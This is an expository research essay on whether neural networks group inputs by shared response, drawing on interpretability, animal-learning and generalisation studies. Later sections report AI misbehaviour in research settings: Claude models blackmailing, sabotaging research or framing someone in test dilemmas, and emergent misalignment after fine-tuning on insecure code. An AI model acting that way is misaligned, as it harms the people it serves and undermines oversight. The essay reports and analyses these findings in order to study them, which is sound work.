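A swap replaces one piece of information with another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a swap in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have stored this answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

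To find out, the researchers approximated part of the network with 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many of them match a recognisable concept. On this prompt, some stood for Texas and others promoted the word "Austin". The researchers then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" and found the corresponding features for California.

Next, they returned to the Dallas prompt, pushed the Texas features below zero and switched on the California features. For one feature of each kind in a single layer, the change is

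$$h' = h - (1+m)\,a_T v_T + s\,a_C v_C$$

Here $v_T$ and $v_C$ are the directions that the two features add to the representation, $a_T$ is the activity of the Texas feature on the Dallas prompt, and $a_C$ is the activity of the California feature on the Oakland prompt. The numbers $m$ and $s$ set the strength of the swap. After the swap, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not have produced that answer.

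Other interventions affected the two steps separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that called for a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that called for a capital led the model to give answers that were not capitals. The researchers also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a stored association alongside the two-step route.

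One of the Texas features seems to stand for a fact about the situation, which the network can use for more than one response. The feature is also active in text about law and government in Texas, where other words come next. This prompt alone can't show whether the Texas features only mark a response class, because every Texan city calls for the answer "Austin" here.

These examples are selected successes, since the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some swaps also needed unusually strong changes, which might affect the output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

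### Harmful requests and refused requests

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. A model could do this by sorting requests into those it should refuse and those it should answer, without separately representing harm.

Researchers often look for a "refusal direction" by comparing average representations at the last token of the prompt. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests:

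$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}\|}$$

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so comparing the two cannot distinguish a signal for harm from a signal for refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who studied next-token prediction.) For chat versions of the open models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they collected plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, including some of each that a model accepted and some that it refused.

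The researchers read the representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. At both places the model has processed the full request. They used the correctly handled requests to define two clusters, then checked which cluster the mishandled requests were closer to.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
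|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

Zhao and colleagues found that representations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model was going to refuse.

To test whether the models used these signals, the researchers steered them along a direction for each. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests, taken at the end of each request. In Llama 2, it was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine about 0.1). Yet adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

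A test called *reply inversion* separated the effects. The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so harmful requests called for agreement and harmless ones for a word associated with refusal. The table shows their two examples.

| Request | Without steering | Steered along harmfulness | Steered along refusal |
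|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request made the model answer that the request could *not* cause harm. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made the answer "Certainly" more likely. The direction seems instead to promote words that express refusal, whatever the question.

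A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may act only on refusal words. They wrote that when the model isn't instructed to choose between two words, steering along the direction sometimes makes it decline to answer and sometimes makes it reply with something like "No". It is therefore unclear whether the models represent declining to answer as such. The objection does not affect the finding that the two directions have different effects, and *HARC* (2026) also reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

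### Is harmfulness a response class?

The clusters at the end of the request don't clearly show whether the model groups requests by harmfulness or by the response they call for. A response class depends on the response that training *calls for*, and training calls for refusing harmful requests, including those the model wrongly accepts. So in ordinary conversation, both ways of sorting requests give the same two groups.

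Reply inversion is the stronger argument because it changes the required response without changing how harmful the request is. The harmfulness direction led to refusal in ordinary conversation and to "Certainly" in the inverted task, so it marks more than a class of requests to refuse. Harmfulness could still be called a response class if the response is defined more broadly, to include the answers to all questions that might follow a request.

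The narrower response-class view fits the evidence better at the end of the prompt, where requests that will get the same response cluster together. Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. Different kinds of harm therefore seem to converge on a shared response signal just before the model begins its reply. This convergence occurs across positions in the prompt, so it doesn't by itself show that deeper layers represent the response more strongly.

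Training on responses may have shaped the harmfulness signal too. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude that represent harmful requests in general and are active mainly in conversations with an assistant. These features receive input from features for particular kinds of harmful content, which are active mainly in ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the model formed the general category during its later training as an assistant, from concepts it already had.

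*harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of the open model OLMo, offers some support. Harmfulness directions from late in the model's initial training on text had a modest effect on the finished chat model, while directions from any stage of later training worked much better. Some of the structure was apparently present before the model was trained as an assistant.

### From input features to output features

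Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar progression through the layers of Claude. On most prompts, the first features in a chain represented tokens or other simple properties of the input, the middle ones were more abstract, and the last ones promoted or suppressed particular output tokens.

Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. If the response is the next token, the three prompts belong to different response classes, because each calls for a different token. But many of the same middle-layer features were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. The middle layers had grouped the prompts by meaning, and the output features then selected a word in the right language. The grouping was incomplete,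 because only 10 of the 27 shared features played a major part in the model's answer in all three languages.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this change with depth in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large set, and sampled 100 features per layer. From each feature's direction and the model's final weights, they calculated which 20 tokens it should promote, and then gave it two scores:

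- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among its 20 tokens.
- The *output score* measures how far amplifying the feature raises the rank and probability of the most favoured of those tokens after a neutral phrase.

In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

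One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature for "hair" in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

A feature with a low output score can still be used. The "primary" feature had an output score of almost zero because it promoted "school" rather than "primary", but it clearly affected the text. The two scores distinguish features that describe the input from features that promote a response, and the network may use both. The output features also fit the earlier evidence that the geometry of labels is strongest near the output.

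### Vectors that stand for a task

Some middle-layer signals represent the kind of response a prompt calls for. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that demonstrate a task with a few examples. A prompt might pair several words with their opposites and leave the last pair unfinished. They found that a small number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, carried a compact representation of the task.

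Adding up the activations of these heads gives a *function vector*. When the researchers inserted one into a prompt with no examples, the model still performed the task, with the strongest effects in the middle layers. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes similar effects from "task vectors", which another group extracted from a model's hidden representations.

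The same function vector for opposites can work for both "hot" and "small", although the answers, "cold" and "large", are different. It groups prompts by the rule that connects the question to the answer. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about which outputs are possible, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct them, so the vector for opposites contains more than a list of likely answers.

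As with refusal, the position in the prompt matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors in Qwen3 models tended to be active only at key colons in the prompt, where an answer comes next. In the same study, function vectors did not work in Gemma 3 models without examples, so the finding may not hold for all language models.

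### A simulated rodent

In a network that controls a body, many different situations call for the same movement. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, trained one network to control a simulated rat in four tasks: running over gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a bowl-shaped area, and tapping an orb twice with a 0.8-second pause. The network received no task label and had to infer the task from what the rat could see.

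Information from the eyes and body entered a recurrent *core* layer. The core's output went to one to three *policy* layers, which produced the movements and also received some of the sensory information directly. Merel and colleagues compared the layers' activity during behaviours that occurred in several tasks, such as running and spinning. The codes for a behaviour in the policy layers were fairly similar across some of the tasks, while those in the core differed more from task to task.

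Interventions supported this difference. Holding the activity of 64 units in the last policy layer at its average level disrupted a spinning jump. When the researchers did the same to core units, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. Replaying activity recorded during earlier spins triggered new ones only some of the time, but more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. In the core, it usually produced short dashes instead.

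The policy layers thus grouped situations partly by the movement they called for, and the network used those codes to move. Depth may not explain why the core differed, because the core learned to predict future reward and the researchers blocked the training signal for movements from reaching it. It therefore had no direct pressure to group situations by movement. Networks with a single policy layer shared more of their codes across tasks than networks with more policy layers, which the researchers attribute to their smaller capacity.

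### One function, many geometries

The comparison between the rat's tasks relied partly on *representational similarity analysis*, which compares the pattern of similarities among representations. In the two-layer linear network of Braun and colleagues, the similarities between all pairs of inputs are the entries of

$$H^\top H = X^\top W_1^\top W_1 X$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and the columns of $H$ are their representations. The change of weights described earlier, from $W_1$ to $QW_1$ and from $W_2$ to $W_2Q^{-1}$, turns this matrix into $X^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q W_1 X$. Unless $Q$ only rotates or reflects the representations, the similarities will generally change.

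A made-up example shows how far they can change. Inputs A, B and C are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The required output is the first number, so A and B belong to the same response class. All three networks below give the right outputs.

| Network | A | B | C | Distance A to B | Distance A to C | Final weights | Total squared size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | 5 |
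| Stretched | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 10) | (−0.1, 0) | 10 | 0.2 | (10, 0) | 200 |
| Smallest | (0.76, 0) | (0.76, 0) | (−0.76, 0) | 0 | 1.52 | (1.32, 0) | 3.46 |

In the stretched network, A is fifty times closer to C than to B, although A and B have the same output. The network's final step does not use the second number, so it treats A and B identically. Someone who looked only at distances would miss this and conclude that the network does not group inputs by response.

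Similarity alone therefore doesn't show whether the later layers treat two inputs alike or separate them. Braun and colleagues also tested how well linear regression could predict one network's representations from another's. The result depended more on the type of solution each network had found than on whether the two computed the same function.

Neither good performance on new inputs nor robustness to noise in the inputs restores the link between function and similarity, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same for every choice of $Q$. Noise in the parameters does restore it. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $P$ training inputs is

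$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2 + c\right)$$

where $c$ does not depend on the weights. The first two terms are the squared sizes of the representations and of the final weights, which the last column of the table adds together. Minimising this loss fixes all the similarities and rules out the stretched network. It also merges A and B, much as the penalty on size merges same-label inputs in the averaging argument for neural collapse.

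Requiring the smallest weights that solve the task also determines the similarities, but these similarities reflect both the required outputs and the statistics of the inputs. In a linear network, either condition gives training inputs with the same output the same representation.

The proofs don't determine which solution gradient descent will find. In a non-linear network trained on handwritten digits from small starting weights, Braun and colleagues found representations that reflected the digit classes. They then rearranged the representations of 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. The researchers note that gradient descent may inherently tend towards solutions with small weights. So clusters of inputs with the same response are better evidence of how a network works if its training penalised large weights or started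 from small ones.

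## Whether a new response taught for one input spreads to the rest of its class

Psychologists can test for response-defined classes without looking inside a brain or a network. They teach an animal that two dissimilar stimuli, A and B, both call for response X. Then they teach it a new response, Y, for A alone. If the animal also responds to B with Y, it has apparently learned to treat A and B as alike because they shared a response. This effect is called *acquired equivalence*. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests for a similar spread among strings that lead to the same state.

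### Colours and lines

*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) describes the experiment with pigeons. On each trial, the bird saw a light or a line, then chose between two options and earned a reward if it chose correctly.

| Stage | Red light | Vertical line | Green light | Horizontal line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lesson | large circle | large circle | small circle | small circle |
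| Second lesson | blue | not shown | white | not shown |
| Test: what the pigeons tended to choose | not shown | blue | not shown | white |

The pigeons had no training on which colour to choose after a line. A red light doesn't look like a vertical line, so physical similarity can't explain the result. A general liking for blue can't explain it either, because the same birds tended to choose white after the horizontal line.

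*Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons, addresses the objection that giving two categories the same response falls far short of having a common representation of them. In reply, it cites experiments like this one, in which new learning about one category carried over to a dissimilar category with the same response. The effect also appears with arbitrary groups of unrelated stimuli, so in pigeons a shared response is enough to form a class. Classes also form when the stimuli share a reward or an associated stimulus instead of a response.

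### When a lesson should carry over in a network

The simplest case is a network that keeps its representations $h$ fixed and learns a new output $v \cdot h$, with the weights $v$ starting at zero. Each training step on A adds a multiple of $h(A)$ to $v$. Once A produces the full new response, B produces this share of it:

$$\text{share}(A \to B) = \frac{h(A)\cdot h(B)}{\|h(A)\|^2}$$

The share is 1 if the representations of A and B have merged and 0 if they are at right angles. The response-class view therefore predicts acquired equivalence wherever training has merged the representations of inputs that have the same answer.

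The three made-up linear networks compared earlier all gave A and B the same output, but they would pass on new lessons very differently.

| Network | Share of a lesson on A that reaches B | Share of a lesson on B that reaches A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stretched | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Smallest | 1 | 1 |

In the stretched network, B has a large component that the old task ignores. Training on B mostly changes the weights on that component, which A lacks, so little of the new response spreads to A. Researchers who taught only A would see the response spread to B and conclude that the two inputs form a class, so the test needs to run in both directions. When the earlier layers can change too, the same formula holds for a small training step if $h$ is replaced by the gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters.

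### Sidman's stricter test

The psychologist Murray Sidman set a higher standard, called *stimulus equivalence*. In a matching task, the subject sees a sample and picks one of several comparison stimuli. After training on a few pairs, the subject must pass three tests without further training:

- *Reflexivity*: it matches each stimulus to itself.
- *Symmetry*: having learned to choose B for A, it chooses A for B.
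- *Transitivity*: having learned to choose B for A and C for B, it chooses C for A.

These conditions define an equivalence relation in mathematics. The pigeons in the colour experiment did not have to meet them, since the task never required them to choose a red light when shown a vertical line.

If a class has formed, training on a few pairs should generalize to many untrained ones. Six stimuli need only five trained pairs, which leaves 31 ordered pairs for testing. Of these, 6 test reflexivity, 5 test symmetry and 20 link stimuli that training did not pair.

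Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025) gave these tests to three neural networks in *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*. They used 24 stimuli in four classes of six, so A1 to F1 formed one class, A2 to F2 the next, and so on. Each stimulus had an arbitrary code that didn't indicate its class. One network was a feedforward network with a single hidden layer. The other two were small transformers trained from scratch, a GPT-style one that reads a trial from left to right and a BERT-style one that reads the whole trial at once.

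A fourth competitor, an associative agent, had no means of forming classes. It kept a table that scored each choice for each sample as 1 if rewarded, 0 if unrewarded and about 0.5 if not yet encountered. If a network did no better than this agent, its success would be poor evidence that it had formed a class.

The 18 conditions varied the training in three ways. Training pairs formed a series (A→B, B→C and so on), led from one sample to many comparisons, or led from many samples to one comparison. In some conditions, dummy stimuli replaced the wrong options, so that a network could learn only what to choose, or replaced the right options, so that it could learn only what to reject. Finally, the wrong options for a pair such as A1→B1 were either the usual B2, B3 and B4 or any of the 18 members of the other classes.

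All the agents mastered the training pairs in every condition, but only six of the 72 runs reached 90% on any of the three tests. All six used the wider choice of wrong options, and three of them came from the associative agent.

### Passing by elimination

An agent can pass without forming classes because the wrong options in training are drawn from a wider set. Suppose A1 has been the sample in training, with B1 as the right answer. Over many trials the agent learns that all 18 stimuli outside A1's class are wrong for A1. In a transitivity test, it then has to choose between C1, C2 and C3. It has learned nothing about A1 and C1, but it knows that C2 and C3 are wrong, so it picks C1. It passes the reflexivity test by the same process of elimination.

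Elimination fails only for a stimulus that was never a sample in training, for which the agent has to guess among three options. In the series, that stimulus is F, which is the sample in one of the six reflexivity pairs, so pure elimination should score $(5 + \tfrac{1}{3})/6 = 0.89$. The table gives the calculated scores for two kinds of training, both with the wider wrong options, beside the scores Carrillo and colleagues measured.

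| Training | Agent | Reflexivity | Symmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | Pure elimination (calculated) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Series | Associative agent | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Series | Feedforward | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Series | GPT-style | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Series | BERT-style | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Many-to-one | Pure elimination (calculated) | 0.89 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
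| Many-to-one | Associative agent | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Many-to-one | Feedforward | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The feedforward network's results in the series match the calculation to two decimal places. After many-to-one training, the network also shows the pattern that elimination predicts, with high transitivity and symmetry at chance. This pattern would be hard to explain if the network had formed classes.

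The BERT-style network, however, beat the associative agent on all three tests in the series, although Carrillo and colleagues describe the networks' performance as comparable to the agent's. To score that high, it must have been right on at least about three quarters of the trials with F as the sample, whereas simple elimination would get one third right. It may have reversed its rejections, treating A2 as wrong for F1 because F1 had been wrong for A2, which would be a kind of symmetry but not a class. Chance may also have raised its scores, since each condition had only one run. In the other conditions, including those where dummies replaced the wrong options, its scores were generally below 0.40.

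None of these tests taught the networks a new response, so the networks might fail Sidman's standard and still show acquired equivalence. The many-to-one condition is closest to the pigeon experiment, since five different samples call for the same choice. But in that condition, with the usual wrong options, the GPT-style network scored 0.04 on transitivity, well below chance, so sharing an answer did not lead it to match the samples to one another. Carrillo and colleagues did not examine the networks' representations, which might have grouped the samples anyway.

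Earlier simulations reported more success, including a network called RELNET in 1993 and others in 2012 and 2016. Carrillo and colleagues object that the earlier feedforward networks gave each stimulus a fixed place in the input. "A with B" and "B with A" were therefore the same input, so the symmetry test only repeated the training. One of those studies, by Tovar and Chávez, did find that stimuli from the same class clustered inside the network. People almost always form such classes however the training pairs are arranged, and adults do well with one-to-many training, where every network failed.

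### Networks trained to infer groups

A network can learn to infer groups if its training rewards that skill. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, built networks in which some connections keep changing as the network works through a task. After each trial, these connections follow the rule

$$P \leftarrow \lambda P + \eta\, m\, h_{i}h_{i-1}^{\top}$$

Here $P$ holds the changeable weights between two layers with activities $h_{i-1}$ and $h_i$, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\lambda$ makes old changes fade. The network itself produces the number $m$ after feedback on its answer, and $m$ controls how much the network learns from the trial.

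Gradient descent set the fixed weights over many rounds of practice. Each round had nine new random items in three groups of three, so memorizing the groups from one round didn't help in the next. The network saw two items at a time and reported whether they were in the same group. It learned from 63 of the 81 ordered pairs, then had to judge the other 18. For example, if A was grouped with B and B with C, it had to infer that A was grouped with C.

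Two versions of the network scored 0.95 and 0.93 on the unseen pairs, where always answering "different" would score 0.5. Of the eight other methods tested, five scored at chance and the best scored 0.84. Levine and colleagues also cite a proof that kernel models, which generalise by a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, can infer a ranking from neighbouring pairs but cannot infer groups.

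A further test is closer to acquired equivalence. After the main lesson, the network learned that a new item, D, went with C. It then had to judge D against every other item, a task that practice had not included. It scored 0.86 in one version and 0.84 in the other, so D took on C's whole set of relations from one link. Elimination can't explain the result, because the network had no trials in which D was a wrong choice.

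However, these networks had practised inferring groups thousands of times, which most networks never do. The result shows that a network can extend a new response from one input to the rest of its class, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training produces that ability.

### Facts learned in one direction

Language models fail a test much like Sidman's test of symmetry. A model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may be unable to say who directed the film. Lukas Berglund and others called this the *reversal curse*.

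*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with invented facts. Many facts appeared in both directions during training, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. Others appeared only forwards, and the test asked for their reverse. The simplest training set contained 39,800 sentences that showed how reversal works and 200 facts without their reverse.

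With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the missing reverses was near zero. Networks trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides did better, as did next-token models trained to read a sentence with some words hidden and then predict the full sentence.

| Invented facts | Next-token training | Hidden words, then full sentence | Filling in from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
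| Simple relations | near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Celebrities | near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |

Both methods work better when the network has to predict the first name. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid that name, accuracy fell to 0% in all three sets.

Even the successful networks seem to store a fact and its reverse separately. Their representations of the two were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. In the next-token model, the probe could not distinguish the step to a fact's reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The researchers note that a non-linear link could still exist.

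The reversal curse is evidence against a class made up of all prompts about the same fact, but not against response classes in the narrow sense, because the forward prompt calls for a film and the reverse prompt calls for a name. Next-token training on the forward sentence raises the probability of the film given the name, but the loss has no term for the probability of the name given the film.

Work from 2026 treats the reversal failure more as a product of training order than as a fixed limit. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested separately whether models understand inverse relations, and attributes the failure to left-to-right order. When training included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only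 the training data and got a model with a billion parameters to reverse 50% of test facts, compared with almost none when it was trained on forward facts alone. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with suitable data.

A model that always treated the two sides of a relation as interchangeable would make mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Every dog is a mammal, but not every mammal is a dog. A model therefore has to learn the right inverse for each relation.

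### Facts pieced together

Other things a model learns do carry over between prompts that need different answers. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and others fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) using only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although the training data never named it. The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models.

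The training prompts called for many different numbers, and the test questions called for other kinds of answers. They had the city in common, so the class here is the situation behind the prompts, as the structure view predicts. This does not contradict the reversal curse, because the code for the unnamed city was part of the prompt in both training and testing, whereas reversing a fact turns the old answer into the prompt.

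### Bad examples that spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported a much wider spread, known as *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, could make it give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a few directions in the model's representations that existed before the fine-tuning, which the paper links to the characters a model can play. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, the intervention replaces each representation $h$ with

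$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

throughout the fine-tuning, so the network cannot use those directions while it learns. Without the intervention, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. With it, none were. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's activity to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, also produced broad misalignment.

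Nearly every prompt calls on a chat model to answer in the manner of a helpful assistant, even though the content of the answers varies widely, as it does between questions about code and questions about everyday life. If the response is defined by its manner, most prompts belong to one class, and emergent misalignment looks like acquired equivalence on a large scale. The model learns a new manner for one kind of prompt and also adopts it for other prompts that shared the old manner. Work cited in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fits this reading. Models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets changed along nearly the same direction, and a follow-up argued that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one.

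The new response may spread unevenly through the class, however. Most of the answers in the subspace experiment remained acceptable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the spread varied from question to question, and that they could predict this variation from how the model represented the questions before fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites models that seemed to stop misbehaving after further training on good examples, but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data. A model can evidently associate a response with the narrow context in which it was trained as well as with the broader class.

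Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that most of the quick recovery earlier work had reported after a little good training disappeared once they controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reports that the measured rate depends on who or what judges the answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The subspace experiment gives some reason to take the second problem seriously, because the average coherence of answers also rose, from 85.9 to 96.3, when the misalignment disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour against matched harmless fine-tuning, and describes the reason for the broad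 spread as an open question.

### Good examples that stay put

Training meant to improve a model's conduct can generalize much less widely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that place Anthropic's model Claude in a fictional dilemma, where it has a strong goal and can pursue it by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Their starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of cases.

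The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which it does the right thing. The table compares this with training on other data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
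| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the similar dilemmas lowered the score on this test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice data gave the best audit results, even though that data looked least like the test, because the user had the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

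The similar dilemmas all call for the same response, which is to resist the temptation to misbehave. If the network had grouped situations by that response, the training should have improved its behaviour in the audits too. Instead, it seems to have learned a class of situations that look like the test. Giving reasons changes the response, since the model has to produce an argument that applies to many other cases, and this may be why such training affects behaviour in more situations. But the format of the advice data does not fully explain its wider effect, because the data was also edited more carefully. Misbehaviour rose to 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

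In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though few if any of the stories involved blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of what it had learned applied to "Claude" but not to AI systems in general.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey based this judgement on experience with the models and did not give a measured rate.

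Research on emergent misalignment and research on alignment training judge spread by different standards, so comparing their results doesn't establish that bad conduct spreads while good conduct stays narrow. Researchers call emergent misalignment broad when a quarter of unrelated answers go wrong, but they call alignment training narrow when a fraction of bad behaviour survives it. A lesson that reached a quarter of a class would therefore count as striking spread by the first standard and as failure by the second.

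Some alignment training does spread to new inputs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten separate faults, such as deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on one fault at a time and tried to improve several benchmarks for it together, which would have penalised a fix that suited only one style of question. The training therefore spread to new settings for the same fault, which form a wider class than one test's scenarios but a much narrower one than good conduct in general.

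## Experiments that would tell response classes from memorised cases

Researchers can test for acquired equivalence more cleanly on the five-position line than in ordinary text because they know exactly which strings belong together. They would first train a network to predict the next move, then train copies of it to output A after some strings that end at position 2, and B after some strings that end at positions 1 and 5. Without B, a copy could succeed by always outputting A. This second round of training would include no strings that end at positions 3 or 4. The researchers would then test the copies on new strings that end at any of the five positions.

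In Vafa and colleagues' random-label test, nearly every lesson covered all five positions, so a network could learn each position's label directly. Leaving out positions 3 and 4 shows which of the learned labels a network extends to them when the lesson doesn't give the answer.

The table gives the predictions for this experiment and three others. The last column describes a network without classes, in which the effect of a lesson fades as inputs become less similar.

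| Test | Memorised cases | Groups by situation | Groups by next response | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A taught at 2, B at 1 and 5 | A only for look-alikes of the taught strings | A at 2; no consistent answer at 3 and 4 | A at 2, 3 and 4 | A at 2 and 3, B at 4 |
| Examples needed for a label that splits {2, 3, 4}, compared with one that respects it | Neither label reaches unfamiliar strings | About the same | More for the label that splits | About the same, if the labels are well matched |
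| New reply taught for one topic and one required response | Spreads to near copies | Spreads within the topic | Spreads to other topics that need the same response | Spreads to prompts with similar wording |
| Test items share no symbols with the lesson | No spread | Spread | Spread | No spread |

The line can test response classes only if those classes are based on the next move, because classes based on the walker's whole future are the same as positions.

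### Nearby positions

Networks often generalise by similarity. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* defines a classifier as locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions a lot for similar inputs and little for dissimilar ones. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (2020) illustrates the finding with photographs, where a training step on a tiger has a large effect on predictions for other tigers and for cats, but a small one on those for planes. According to *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021), this effect appears very early in training, long before accuracy levels off.

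Spread from position 2 to position 3 is therefore weak evidence of a class, because the two are neighbours. Position 4 is a better test because it is two steps from position 2, where the answer is A, but only one step from position 5, where the answer is B. A network that generalises by similarity would lean towards B at position 4, while one that groups positions by their next moves would lean towards A.

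Positions 2 and 4 are also each one step from a wall, so a network that represented distance to the nearest wall might carry the label from one to the other without grouping positions by legal moves. A line of nine positions would separate these explanations. Suppose the lesson assigns label A to position 2 and label B to positions 1 and 9. Grouping by legal moves predicts A at every position from 3 to 8. Similarity predicts A at 3, 4 and 5 and B at 6, 7 and 8. Distance to the wall predicts A at 8 but makes no clear prediction in the middle.

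### Look-alike strings

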